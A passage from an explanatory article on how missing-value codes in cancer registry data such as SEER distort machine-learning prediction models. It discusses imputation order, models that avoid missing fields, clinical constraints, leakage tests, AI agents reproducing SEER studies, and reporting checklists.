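The analyst should split the patients into training and test groups before imputing missing values, then fit the imputation model to the training patients only and apply it unchanged to the test patients. Fixed rules from the codebook, such as replacing 98 with a blank, can come before the split because they do not depend on the patients in the file.

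In *A dual-validated machine learning model for predicting 3-year mortality*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 1,747 SEER patients with atypical carcinoid, a rare lung tumour. Fourteen of the 21 candidate predictors lacked some values, with up to 52.6 per cent missing for a single predictor. The researchers made the mistake of imputing the whole dataset before they set aside 446 later patients and divided the others into training and test groups. They acknowledge that information from the later patients therefore influenced the training data. The model's AUC was 0.802 in the test group and 0.839 in the later patients, but the study does not show how much the order of the steps affected these figures.

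The study's table also lists chemotherapy as "No" for 1,000 of the 1,301 earlier patients. SEER's category is "no/unknown", so the researchers probably treated missing treatment records as real answers. Imputing values in the correct order would not have fixed this.

A log of the recoding rules makes such choices visible. Each entry should give the field, the years it applies to, the original code and its meaning, the new value and status, and the number of records that changed. An entry might record that the analyst replaced 98 in the positive-node field with a blank and the status "not examined" for 200 patients. The counts also help find mistakes, since a rule that changes no records may contain an outdated code.

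The log should also name the SEER release, since SEER revises its data every year. Hegselmann and colleagues used text files that SEER no longer offers, but their published settings and code still show which patients and fields they used. ARMD-Predict stores a list of the recoded columns and the values that fill their gaps with each model, and applies the same rules during training, prediction and SHAP analysis.

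### Models that avoid missing fields

An analyst can also train a model that rarely needs the fields with gaps. Stempfle and colleagues measure a model's reliance on missing data, ρ, as the share of patients for whom the model needs at least one value that is missing. Training then minimises:

average prediction error + α × ρ

The setting α controls how strongly the model avoids gaps. At α = 0, it trains as usual.

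In one of their examples, doctors want to identify patients with cognitive impairment. An ordinary decision tree first uses the result of a brain scan, which 77 per cent of patients lack, and reaches an AUC of 0.74. A tree trained with the penalty starts with a short cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores, all of whom had one. This tree never needs a missing value, and its AUC is 0.73.

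A linear model cannot ask questions in sequence, so it needs a value for every field with a non-zero coefficient. Stempfle and colleagues therefore adapt lasso, a method that penalises the size of coefficients and sets many of them to zero. For field j, the penalty on each unit of the coefficient is:

λ + α × mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the share of patients with no value for the field, and λ is the ordinary lasso penalty. With λ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.01 for a field with no missing values, 0.03 for a node count missing in 20 per cent of patients, and 0.09 for a field missing in 77 per cent.

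Stempfle and colleagues tested these models on six datasets. The table gives the results for four of them, which concern dementia (ADNI), credit risk (FICO), life expectancy (LIFE) and high blood pressure (NHANES). "Ordinary" refers to logistic regression and XGBoost, and "avoiding" to the corresponding models with the penalty.

| Dataset | Type of model | AUC, ordinary | AUC, avoiding | Reliance, ordinary | Reliance, avoiding |
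|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | Linear | 0.720 | 0.684 | 64% | 12% |
| | Boosted trees | 0.790 | 0.785 | 61% | 2% |
| FICO | Linear | 0.791 | 0.758 | 75% | 6% |
| | Boosted trees | 0.784 | 0.756 | 69% | 6% |
| LIFE | Linear | 0.987 | 0.977 | 63% | 21% |
| | Boosted trees | 0.982 | 0.959 | 56% | 17% |
| NHANES | Linear | 0.851 | 0.845 | 100% | 0.4% |
| | Boosted trees | 0.848 | 0.832 | 96% | 0.3% |

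The models lost between 0.005 and 0.036 in AUC and relied on far fewer missing values. Stempfle and colleagues accepted some loss by design, since they chose the setting with the lowest reliance on missing values among all those with an AUC of at least 95 per cent of the best.

The method works best when doctors' decisions produce a pattern of missing values that the model can learn, as with the brain scans. If values are missing completely at random, the model can avoid them only by not using the field. If missingness itself predicts the outcome, a model with missingness indicators may be more accurate. If doctors stop scanning everyone with a low score, the tree will require scan results that do not exist.

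For registry data, the analyst has to recode first, or the program will calculate a reliance of zero for the node field and apply no penalty. Even after recoding, a model with low reliance can still use the pattern of gaps. For example, a tree could first split on whether the pathologist examined any nodes and use the positive count only for patients whose nodes were examined. It would never need a missing count, but its first split would separate out the same patients that code 98 marks.

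### Constraints from clinicians

Another way to restrict a model is to require that its predictions agree with medical knowledge. For example, a monotone constraint can require that predicted survival never rises as the cancer's stage increases, if everything else stays the same. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested such constraints on National Cancer Database records of 85,432 men who had received surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The models predicted whether each man would be alive ten years after treatment.

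Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival. From the answers and further discussion with one clinician, they chose nine features that should only ever lower it:

- age and other illnesses
- four measures of stage
- the PSA level
- two parts of the Gleason score

They then trained XGBoost models with and without these constraints.

The models with and without the constraints both had an AUC of 0.77. Without the constraints, predicted survival rose and fell erratically as stage, PSA and one part of the Gleason score increased, even though the model was trained on 68,345 patients. With them, predicted survival only fell or stayed level. In repeated tests on smaller samples, the constraints improved accuracy when there were only 100 or 200 training patients and made no clear difference with more. When Vallon and colleagues reversed the constraints,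 so that a higher stage could only improve predicted survival, accuracy fell at every sample size.

They also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model from its explanations. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient, the clinicians saw two SHAP charts with the five most important features and chose the better prediction. They chose the constrained model 47.7 per cent of the time (confidence interval 41.2 to 54.2), so they had no overall preference for it. The odds of choosing it rose by about 34 per cent with each additional unit of difference between the two explanations (p = 0.031), and the average difference was about 5 units. The models in this test were trained on only 400 patients, and only one clinician judged each patient.

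These results support using constraints to remove implausible patterns, with little loss of accuracy. They give less support to the idea that clinicians can identify a faulty model from SHAP charts. It is also unclear from the study how the constraints affect predictions for patients with missing values. The tumour's clinical T stage was missing for 30 per cent of the men, and the researchers left these values blank, but their plots of predicted survival cover only recorded stages.

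### What a constraint does to code 98

If code 98 is still in the data, a constraint can make it more harmful. Suppose an analyst requires that the predicted risk of death never falls as the number of cancerous nodes rises. The program applies the rule to every number in the column, so it must give patients with code 98 at least as high a risk as otherwise identical patients with any real count.

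If surgeons mostly leave nodes in place when tumours are small, this forces the model to make large errors. The table uses the version of the 1,000-patient example in which only 10 per cent of patients with code 98 die.

| Value in the node field | Patients | Actual death rate | Predicted without constraint | Predicted with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 or more | 400 | 40% | 40% | 30% |
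| 98 | 200 | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Under the constraint, the best fit gives the last two groups their shared average risk of 30 per cent (180 deaths among 600 patients). The model now predicts three times the actual risk for patients with unexamined nodes and underestimates the risk for those with cancerous nodes. Its AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.56. If the model also has the number of nodes examined, it can correct some of this error, but the explanation for the node field will still be wrong.

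If 70 per cent of patients with code 98 die, as in the original example, the constraint changes nothing, because the risk already rises from 20 to 40 to 70 per cent. This case is harder to detect because the curve rises steadily from 0 to 98, as the clinicians required, and the analyst may take that as evidence that the model has learned the effect of cancerous nodes.

The analyst should therefore recode the column before adding the constraint. Some codes have a natural place on the scale. Code 990 in the older tumour-size field means a microscopic tumour, so the analyst could recode it as 0 or 1 millimetre. Code 98 has no such place, because "not examined" cannot be ranked against a number of cancerous nodes.

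Some fields in ARMD-Predict give the number of days since an event, such as the patient's last antibiotic or last resistant infection. For patients with no earlier event on record, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues deliberately set the field to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. The constraints require that the predicted chance of an antibiotic working never falls as this time increases.

Patients who have never had a resistant infection are more like patients who last had one decades ago than patients who had one last week, so the number correctly places them at the far end of the scale. If the field were blank, XGBoost might group them with patients who had a recent infection. The size of the number doesn't harm a tree model, though it would distort a linear one.

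The choice still assumes that patients with no earlier event on file never had one. A patient who received antibiotics at a hospital outside the four centres may have no record of it and so also get 99,999 days. The value then combines "no" with "unknown", as the 0 in SEER's chemotherapy field does. The constraint makes the error one-sided, because it places every patient with an unknown history at the most favourable end of the scale.

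## Tests that reveal reliance on codes

A recoding log lists the codes an analyst changed but not the ones the analyst overlooked. Several tests can find leftover codes in the data or measure how much a model gains from them. Most need the patient records, but a reader can run one on a published table.

### Spikes and impossible pairs

The quickest test is to count how often each value occurs in a single column and look for values that are far more common than their neighbours. Real node counts become rarer towards the high end, so 200 patients at 98 and almost none in the 80s suggest that 98 is a code. Clusters at 99 or 999 also suggest codes.

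A spike may be a missing-value code, but it needs checking against the codebook because real measurements can also produce spikes. Doctors often round tumour sizes to the nearest centimetre, which creates spikes at 20 and 30 millimetres. The test misses codes that look like common answers, such as the 0 in the chemotherapy field.

Another test looks for impossible combinations of values in two related columns. A patient cannot have more cancerous nodes than examined nodes, so the analyst counts the records that break this rule. Every record with 98 in the positive-node field and 00 in the examined-node field breaks it. Records with 95 or 99 in both fields pass because the two numbers are equal.

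Readers can apply the same rule to published averages, which is how the code shows up in the colorectal, stomach and liver cancer study. Averages are a much weaker test than individual records. Suppose patients with examined nodes have 15 examined and 2 cancerous nodes on average, and a share p of all patients has code 98. The average number of positive nodes exceeds the average number examined only if:

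98p + 2(1 − p) > 15(1 − p), so p > 13/111

With these numbers, a table looks normal until about 12 per cent of patients have the code.

### Searching for disguised missing values

Computer scientists call a code like 98 a disguised missing value. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) defines this as a value that stands for missing data but is among the values the column allows. It therefore passes a database check for empty cells.

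Ronald Pearson drew attention to missing-value codes that pass for real data in 2006, and researchers have since written programs that search for them automatically. One program, FAHES, released in 2018, flags numbers that lie far from the rest of their column, which should find a 98 among node counts. It also searches for ordinary-looking values that seem to replace missing data either at random or in a pattern that other columns explain. Registry codes often do neither, because they can depend on a patient's frailty, which is not recorded.

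*A Catalog of Data Errors* warns that a disguised missing value can become impossible to detect if it occurs only a few times and fits the column's distribution. For SEER data, the codebook is a better starting point than any automatic detection program, which is more useful for files without a codebook.

Counting empty cells, the usual first step in checking a dataset, can miss these codes even in careful work. In *Initial data analysis of the national German transplantation registry*, Klein, Grieser and colleagues (2026) examined data on 14,954 kidney recipients and 9,964 donors. They deliberately treated "not tested" and "unknown" as informative categories rather than missing values. One table, on recipients' virus tests, had no missing values in any column, perhaps partly because of this choice, since such categories are common in test results. The choice is reasonable if the analyst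 keeps track of these categories, but a reader who sees only the percentage of missing values may think that every patient was tested.

Klein and colleagues also used a decision tree to predict from the other columns how many values each record lacked. The columns in the tree's first splits suggest where the gaps come from. An analyst could do the same with SEER data after turning the codes into blanks, although the tree could not point to a cause that the registry never recorded. If the tree splits first on the year of diagnosis, the gaps probably follow changes in the coding rules. If it splits first on the reporting source, the gaps may come from death certificates.

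### The code-only model

A code-only model sees which fields hold missing-value codes and nothing else about the patient. The analyst can build one as follows:

1. Choose the time of prediction, and keep only the patients and fields that belong to it.
2. Split the patients into a training group and a test group. SEER's rows describe tumours, so all rows for one patient must go into the same group.
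3. In every field, replace each real value with the word "recorded" and leave the codes as they are.
4. Give each code in each field its own yes/no column, and delete all other columns, including age and year of diagnosis.
5. Train the same type of model as the one under audit.
6. Calculate its C-index or AUC in the test group.
7. Shuffle the outcomes among the training patients, retrain, and repeat this a few hundred times to see which scores arise by chance. For survival data, each patient's time and status must move together.

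A test score above nearly all the shuffled ones means the codes contain information about survival. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the AUC was 0.64.

A high score from a model trained only on missing-value codes does not prove that the full model uses them, because other fields may supply the same information. For example, if surgeons leave nodes unexamined mainly in older patients, and patients with and without the code for unexamined nodes die at the same rate within each age group, the full model could use age instead of the code.

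| | Patients | With code 98 | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 400 | 200 | 60% |
| Younger | 600 | 30 | 20% |

The code-only model has an AUC of 0.59 because most patients with the code are older. A model that uses only age has an AUC of 0.71, and adding the code does not improve it. The full model could ignore the code and predict just as well. It could also use the code as a partial substitute for age, and the code-only score would be the same either way.

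A full model may still rely on missing-value codes even if a code-only model scores low. For example, if code 98 is associated with a worse outlook for large tumours and a better one for small tumours, the two effects can cancel out in a code-only model, but a full model that includes tumour size can use both. The test also cannot detect reliance on default codes, because the analyst cannot tell them apart from real answers.

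An analyst can test whether the full model uses a code by altering the test records without changing the model. The analyst gives each patient with code 98 a node count drawn from similar patients and a matching number of examined nodes, then compares the predictions before and after. If a tree model uses only the node field, random counts from the other 800 patients would lower the average prediction for the 200 patients with the code from 70 to 30 per cent. A change that large shows that the model relies on the code. Smaller changes are harder to interpret because the altered records may not resemble any real patient. For example, a record may show 12 examined nodes but no surgery.

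### Replacing 98 with another number

The number 98 is arbitrary, so a sound model's predictions should not depend on it. The analyst replaces every 98 with another number that no real count or other code uses, such as 500, retrains the model with the same settings, and compares the predictions for patients whose nodes were examined. If those predictions change by more than they do between ordinary training runs, the model is treating the code as a quantity.

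A Cox model can fail this test badly. In the earlier example, the code dominated the fit, and ten cancerous nodes raised the predicted hazard by 10 per cent. Changing the code from 98 to 500, with the patients' data otherwise the same, lowers the slope to ln(2.5)/500, and ten nodes then raise the predicted hazard by only 2 per cent.

A decision tree passes the test because 500 and 98 are both above every real count, so the order of the patients stays the same. But the tree may still split on the code first. The test therefore detects models that treat the code as a count, but not models that rely on it as a category.

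### Retraining without groups of fields

Another way to measure reliance is to remove suspect fields, retrain, and see how much accuracy the model loses. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this with ten types of model in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. Their data came from a 2022 US health survey of 442,067 people. The models had to identify the 5.7 per cent who reported that they had once been diagnosed with a heart attack.

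Before training the models, the researchers sorted 39 predictors into tiers by their risk of leakage. Two of the predictors, an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan, were likely to follow from a diagnosis of heart disease. The table shows the AUC of four of the models. TabICL is a model pretrained to work with many kinds of tables.

| Predictors | Number | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network | TabICL |
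|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.891 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Without the two suspect fields | 37 | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Also without earlier stroke | 36 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.836 |
| Only facts people can report themselves | 15 | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 |

Removing the two fields lowered each of the ten models' scores by 0.049 to 0.051. Without them, the models differed from one another by only 0.0045 at most. Using a more advanced model therefore made almost no difference, and two of the 39 fields accounted for most of the apparent advantage over simpler predictors. The loss was larger for the area under the precision–recall curve, which focuses on the rare positive cases and fell from 0.428 to 0.264 for XGBoost.

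The two fields contributed 0.05 to the models' accuracy, but leakage may account for only part of this. Angina can be a warning sign years before a heart attack, so some of the contribution may have been legitimate. The model has no dates to show which came first.

For registry data, the analyst could first remove fields that may record death or later events, then fields that SEER has discontinued, and then the status columns that mark missing values. The analyst should remove related fields together. If the analyst removes only one of the two node fields, the other still reveals code 98, so accuracy would drop only slightly and the code would look unimportant.

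A fairness test in the same study shows that a model's results can still differ by sex after sex is removed from the model. At one fixed threshold, an additive model detected 75.4 per cent of women's heart attacks and 89.0 per cent of men's. Over repeated runs, the average gap was 12.8 percentage points. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues deleted every term involving sex, a gap of 4.3 points remained, because other predictors differ between women and men.

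### What bioLeak can and cannot automate

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes a package for the programming language R that can automate some of this work. The package splits data safely, prepares it separately within each training group, and then checks the trained model for signs of leakage.

The case study uses gene activity in 2,015 ovarian cancer samples from 14 studies to predict survival at three years. Korkmaz compares four workflows, each with a single change from the one before. The last includes three deliberately leaked features: the average outcome in each study, a noisy copy of the patient's own outcome, and a summary of gene activity calculated from all the data.

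| Workflow | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole studies held out for testing, 100 selected genes | 0.610 |
| Whole studies held out, all 2,000 genes | 0.682 |
| Samples split at random, all genes | 0.717 |
| Samples split at random, all genes and three leaked features | 0.810 |

Leaked features added 0.093 of the 0.200 difference between the first and last workflows, so comparing only those two would overstate the features' effect. The rest came from using more genes and an easier test, though the exact division depends on the order of the steps. Recoding also often brings other changes, such as separate columns for each stage, so an analyst who tests a model with and without codes should keep everything else the same.

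One of the package's checks, the target scan, looks for individual columns that predict the outcome suspiciously well. It gives each column a score:

score = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The scan flags a column when its score reaches 0.9, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.95, or 0.05 if the column predicts in the opposite direction. It flagged none of the leaked features in the ovarian data. Even the noisy copy of the outcome scored only 0.54.

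Code 98 would also be far below the threshold. In the 1,000-patient example, a yes/no column for the code scores 0.27, and the raw node column, which mixes real counts and 98s, scores 0.41. The scan therefore suits fields that almost give away the outcome, such as a code that only dead patients can have. Such a code must also be common among those patients, or its score will be low too.

The package has a second scan that tests all columns jointly. In the ovarian data, it distinguished the workflow with leaked features (p = 0.0099) from the most careful one (p = 0.267). But in simulations where some features had a real link with the outcome, it flagged every dataset, including those without leakage. Registry files contain age and stage, which are strongly related to survival, so the joint scan would probably flag almost any of them.

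The package is more limited for survival models. It accepts survival times and can calculate a C-index, but neither its target scan nor its shuffle test with retraining works with them. All of Korkmaz's experiments use yes/no or similar labels. Researchers could convert survival times to a five-year label to run the scans, but that brings back the problem of censored patients.

A more promising feature for registry work is the paired comparison. It trains two versions of a workflow on identical splits of the data and calculates the difference for each repeat r:

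Δᵣ = score of the first version − score of the second version

A test for reliance on codes could compare a version of the analysis that includes the status columns with one that leaves them out. Korkmaz recommends at least 20 repeats. In the ovarian data, 20 repeats gave an average difference of 0.180 between the leaky and careful versions, with a confidence interval from 0.172 to 0.186. The comparison can use the C-index, although Korkmaz does not test it on survival data.

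### Separate results for complete and coded records

The analyst can also divide the test patients into those with complete data and those with codes, and calculate the AUC or C-index in each group. The table shows the results for a tree model that uses only the node field, with the same 1,000 invented patients.

| Test patients | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Node count recorded | 800 | 0.62 |
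| Code 98 | 200 | 0.50 |

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either group because 39 per cent of the pairs that count towards it consist of one patient with code 98 and one without, and the model orders 84 per cent of those pairs correctly. Much of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from distinguishing the two groups. The model cannot rank patients with code 98 against one another.

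This pattern is a reason for suspicion, but the gap does not measure how much the code contributes. Patients with complete data may be more alike, for example because all were fit enough for surgery, and similar patients are harder to rank. The groups can also be small, which makes the figures imprecise. The analyst should also compare predicted and actual deaths in each group, since a model can rank patients well and still overestimate everyone's risk.

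### Other coding periods and other registries

A model that relies on missing-value codes should predict less accurately where people record data differently. To test this, the analyst trains the model on one period or registry and applies it unchanged to another. A large fall in accuracy may indicate reliance on the codes, particularly if it occurs mainly among patients whose records contain them. New treatments or a different mix of patients can also reduce accuracy, so the result is easier to interpret alongside separate figures for complete and coded records.

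Even within one dataset, the way the data are split affects measured performance. In the ovarian study, holding out whole studies lowered the AUC from 0.717 to 0.682. Korkmaz also simulated data in which no feature had a real link with the outcome, then added the average outcome of each laboratory batch as a feature. The model did significantly better than chance in 98 per cent of runs when samples from the same batch could appear in both training and test groups, but in only 2 per cent when the test held out whole batches.

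Holding out a registry would be a similar test, but many users cannot run it because SEER's standard research files leave out geography. All users can split the data by period, though the length of follow-up limits which survival outcomes they can test. With follow-up to the end of 2022, a model tested on patients diagnosed in 2018 and 2019, after the change to the current coding system, would have to predict survival at three years or less. The date-only tests described earlier can show whether differences in follow-up still affect the result.

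A frozen test can also miss the problem if it leaves out the fields that changed. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, and the AUC changed by less than 0.002. By then, two questions had moved to a part of the survey that was optional for each state, so 98.7 per cent of the 2023 records were incomplete, compared with 42.9 per cent in 2022. The researchers used only questions from the core survey in both years, which was sensible for a screening tool. But the test therefore could not show how a model would behave after a field became mostly blank, as SEER's older tumour-size field did in 2016.

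### AI agents that repeat SEER studies

Most of these tests require rebuilding the original analysis, which takes time. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, tested whether AI agents could do this for 20 published SEER papers. They call their collection of papers, data and manuals SEER-Repro. An agent read each paper, wrote its own code and compared its results with the published ones. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5 per cent of the original.

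The agent reproduced 77.4 per cent of 2,190 individual claims, came close on another 3.5 per cent and failed on 19.2 per cent. Of the 420 failures, 251 were due to problems with the data, mostly unavailable records or fields. Another 47 occurred because the paper did not describe the analysis well enough to repeat it, and 48 were due to the agent's errors.

The agents then looked for choices in each analysis that a researcher could reasonably have made differently, and reran the analysis with the alternatives. Liu and colleagues had them consider ten kinds of choice, including how to handle missing data. The agents also received notes on the codes that mark missing values in the SEER table, so the tests could cover those codes. But the agents selected at most 20 choices per paper, and the published results do not show how often they tested missing data or what happened when they did.

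Across all kinds of choice, the agents flagged 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings (9.5 per cent) because an alternative seemed to change an important conclusion. A doctor on the research team examined ten of the flagged analyses. Nine did not show that a defensible alternative changed the conclusion, and one needed further review.

In one of the nine, a coding choice changed the result. A study of bone cancer had found no significant improvement in survival after the 1990s. An agent replaced SEER's category for bone and joint cancers with the underlying codes for the tumour's location, which added 3,974 records, and found a significant improvement. The doctor judged the original category more suitable because the extra records changed which diseases the study covered. An agent can run such a comparison with little help, but someone who knows the registry still has to decide which version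 makes sense.

These results are encouraging for the 20 papers, but they do not establish how codes affect prediction models. The papers mainly describe trends in cancer rates and survival, and none studies machine-learning predictions. The robustness tests also covered only findings that the agent had fully reproduced. A paper that does not explain how it handled unknown values may be harder to reproduce, so the least transparent analyses were probably more likely to be excluded before these tests.

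### Whether the checklists would catch a stored code

Medical journals and reviewers often use checklists to judge prediction studies. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) asks researchers to describe how they prepared the data and handled missing values, and how and when they measured each predictor. These descriptions would help a reader find a stored code if the researchers knew about it. But if their software had reported no missing values in the node column, they could answer every item honestly without mentioning code 98.

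A scoring tool, *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025), helps reviewers compare papers by how completely they report their methods. A paper whose data still contain a missing-value code could receive a high score, because the tool measures how complete the reporting is, not whether the data are correct. Most of the SEER prediction studies that Collins, Dhiman and Tsegaye reviewed followed no reporting guideline.

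*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Five of the topics are directly relevant to missing-value codes.

| What the assessor has to judge | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Whether all patients' predictors had the same definition and assessment | Fields whose codes changed between periods |
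| Whether the people who assessed the predictors were unaware of the outcome | Codes taken from an autopsy or death certificate |
| Whether the predictors are available when the model is meant to be used | Code 98 in a model for use before surgery |
| Whether the analysis handled numeric and categorical predictors appropriately | Code 98 in a column of counts |
| Whether the analysis handled missing and censored data appropriately | Coded records that remain after the removal of incomplete rows |

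The question about timing is the most useful of these because an assessor can often answer it from the list of predictors. The tool also includes a question on whether the researchers avoided data leakage, but Moons and colleagues define leakage as training data entering the evaluation. If the researchers kept the training and test patients apart, a code that records a patient's death would not count as leakage under that definition, so an assessor would have to catch it with the question about timing.

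The last two questions in the table should help an assessor catch a 98 stored as a node count, but only if the assessor knows it is there. If a paper states that the researchers removed all rows with missing values and analysed the node count as a number, an assessor without the codebook would probably approve both steps. An assessor might notice the error by comparing the average number of positive nodes with the average number examined, but none of the tool's 34 questions requires that comparison.
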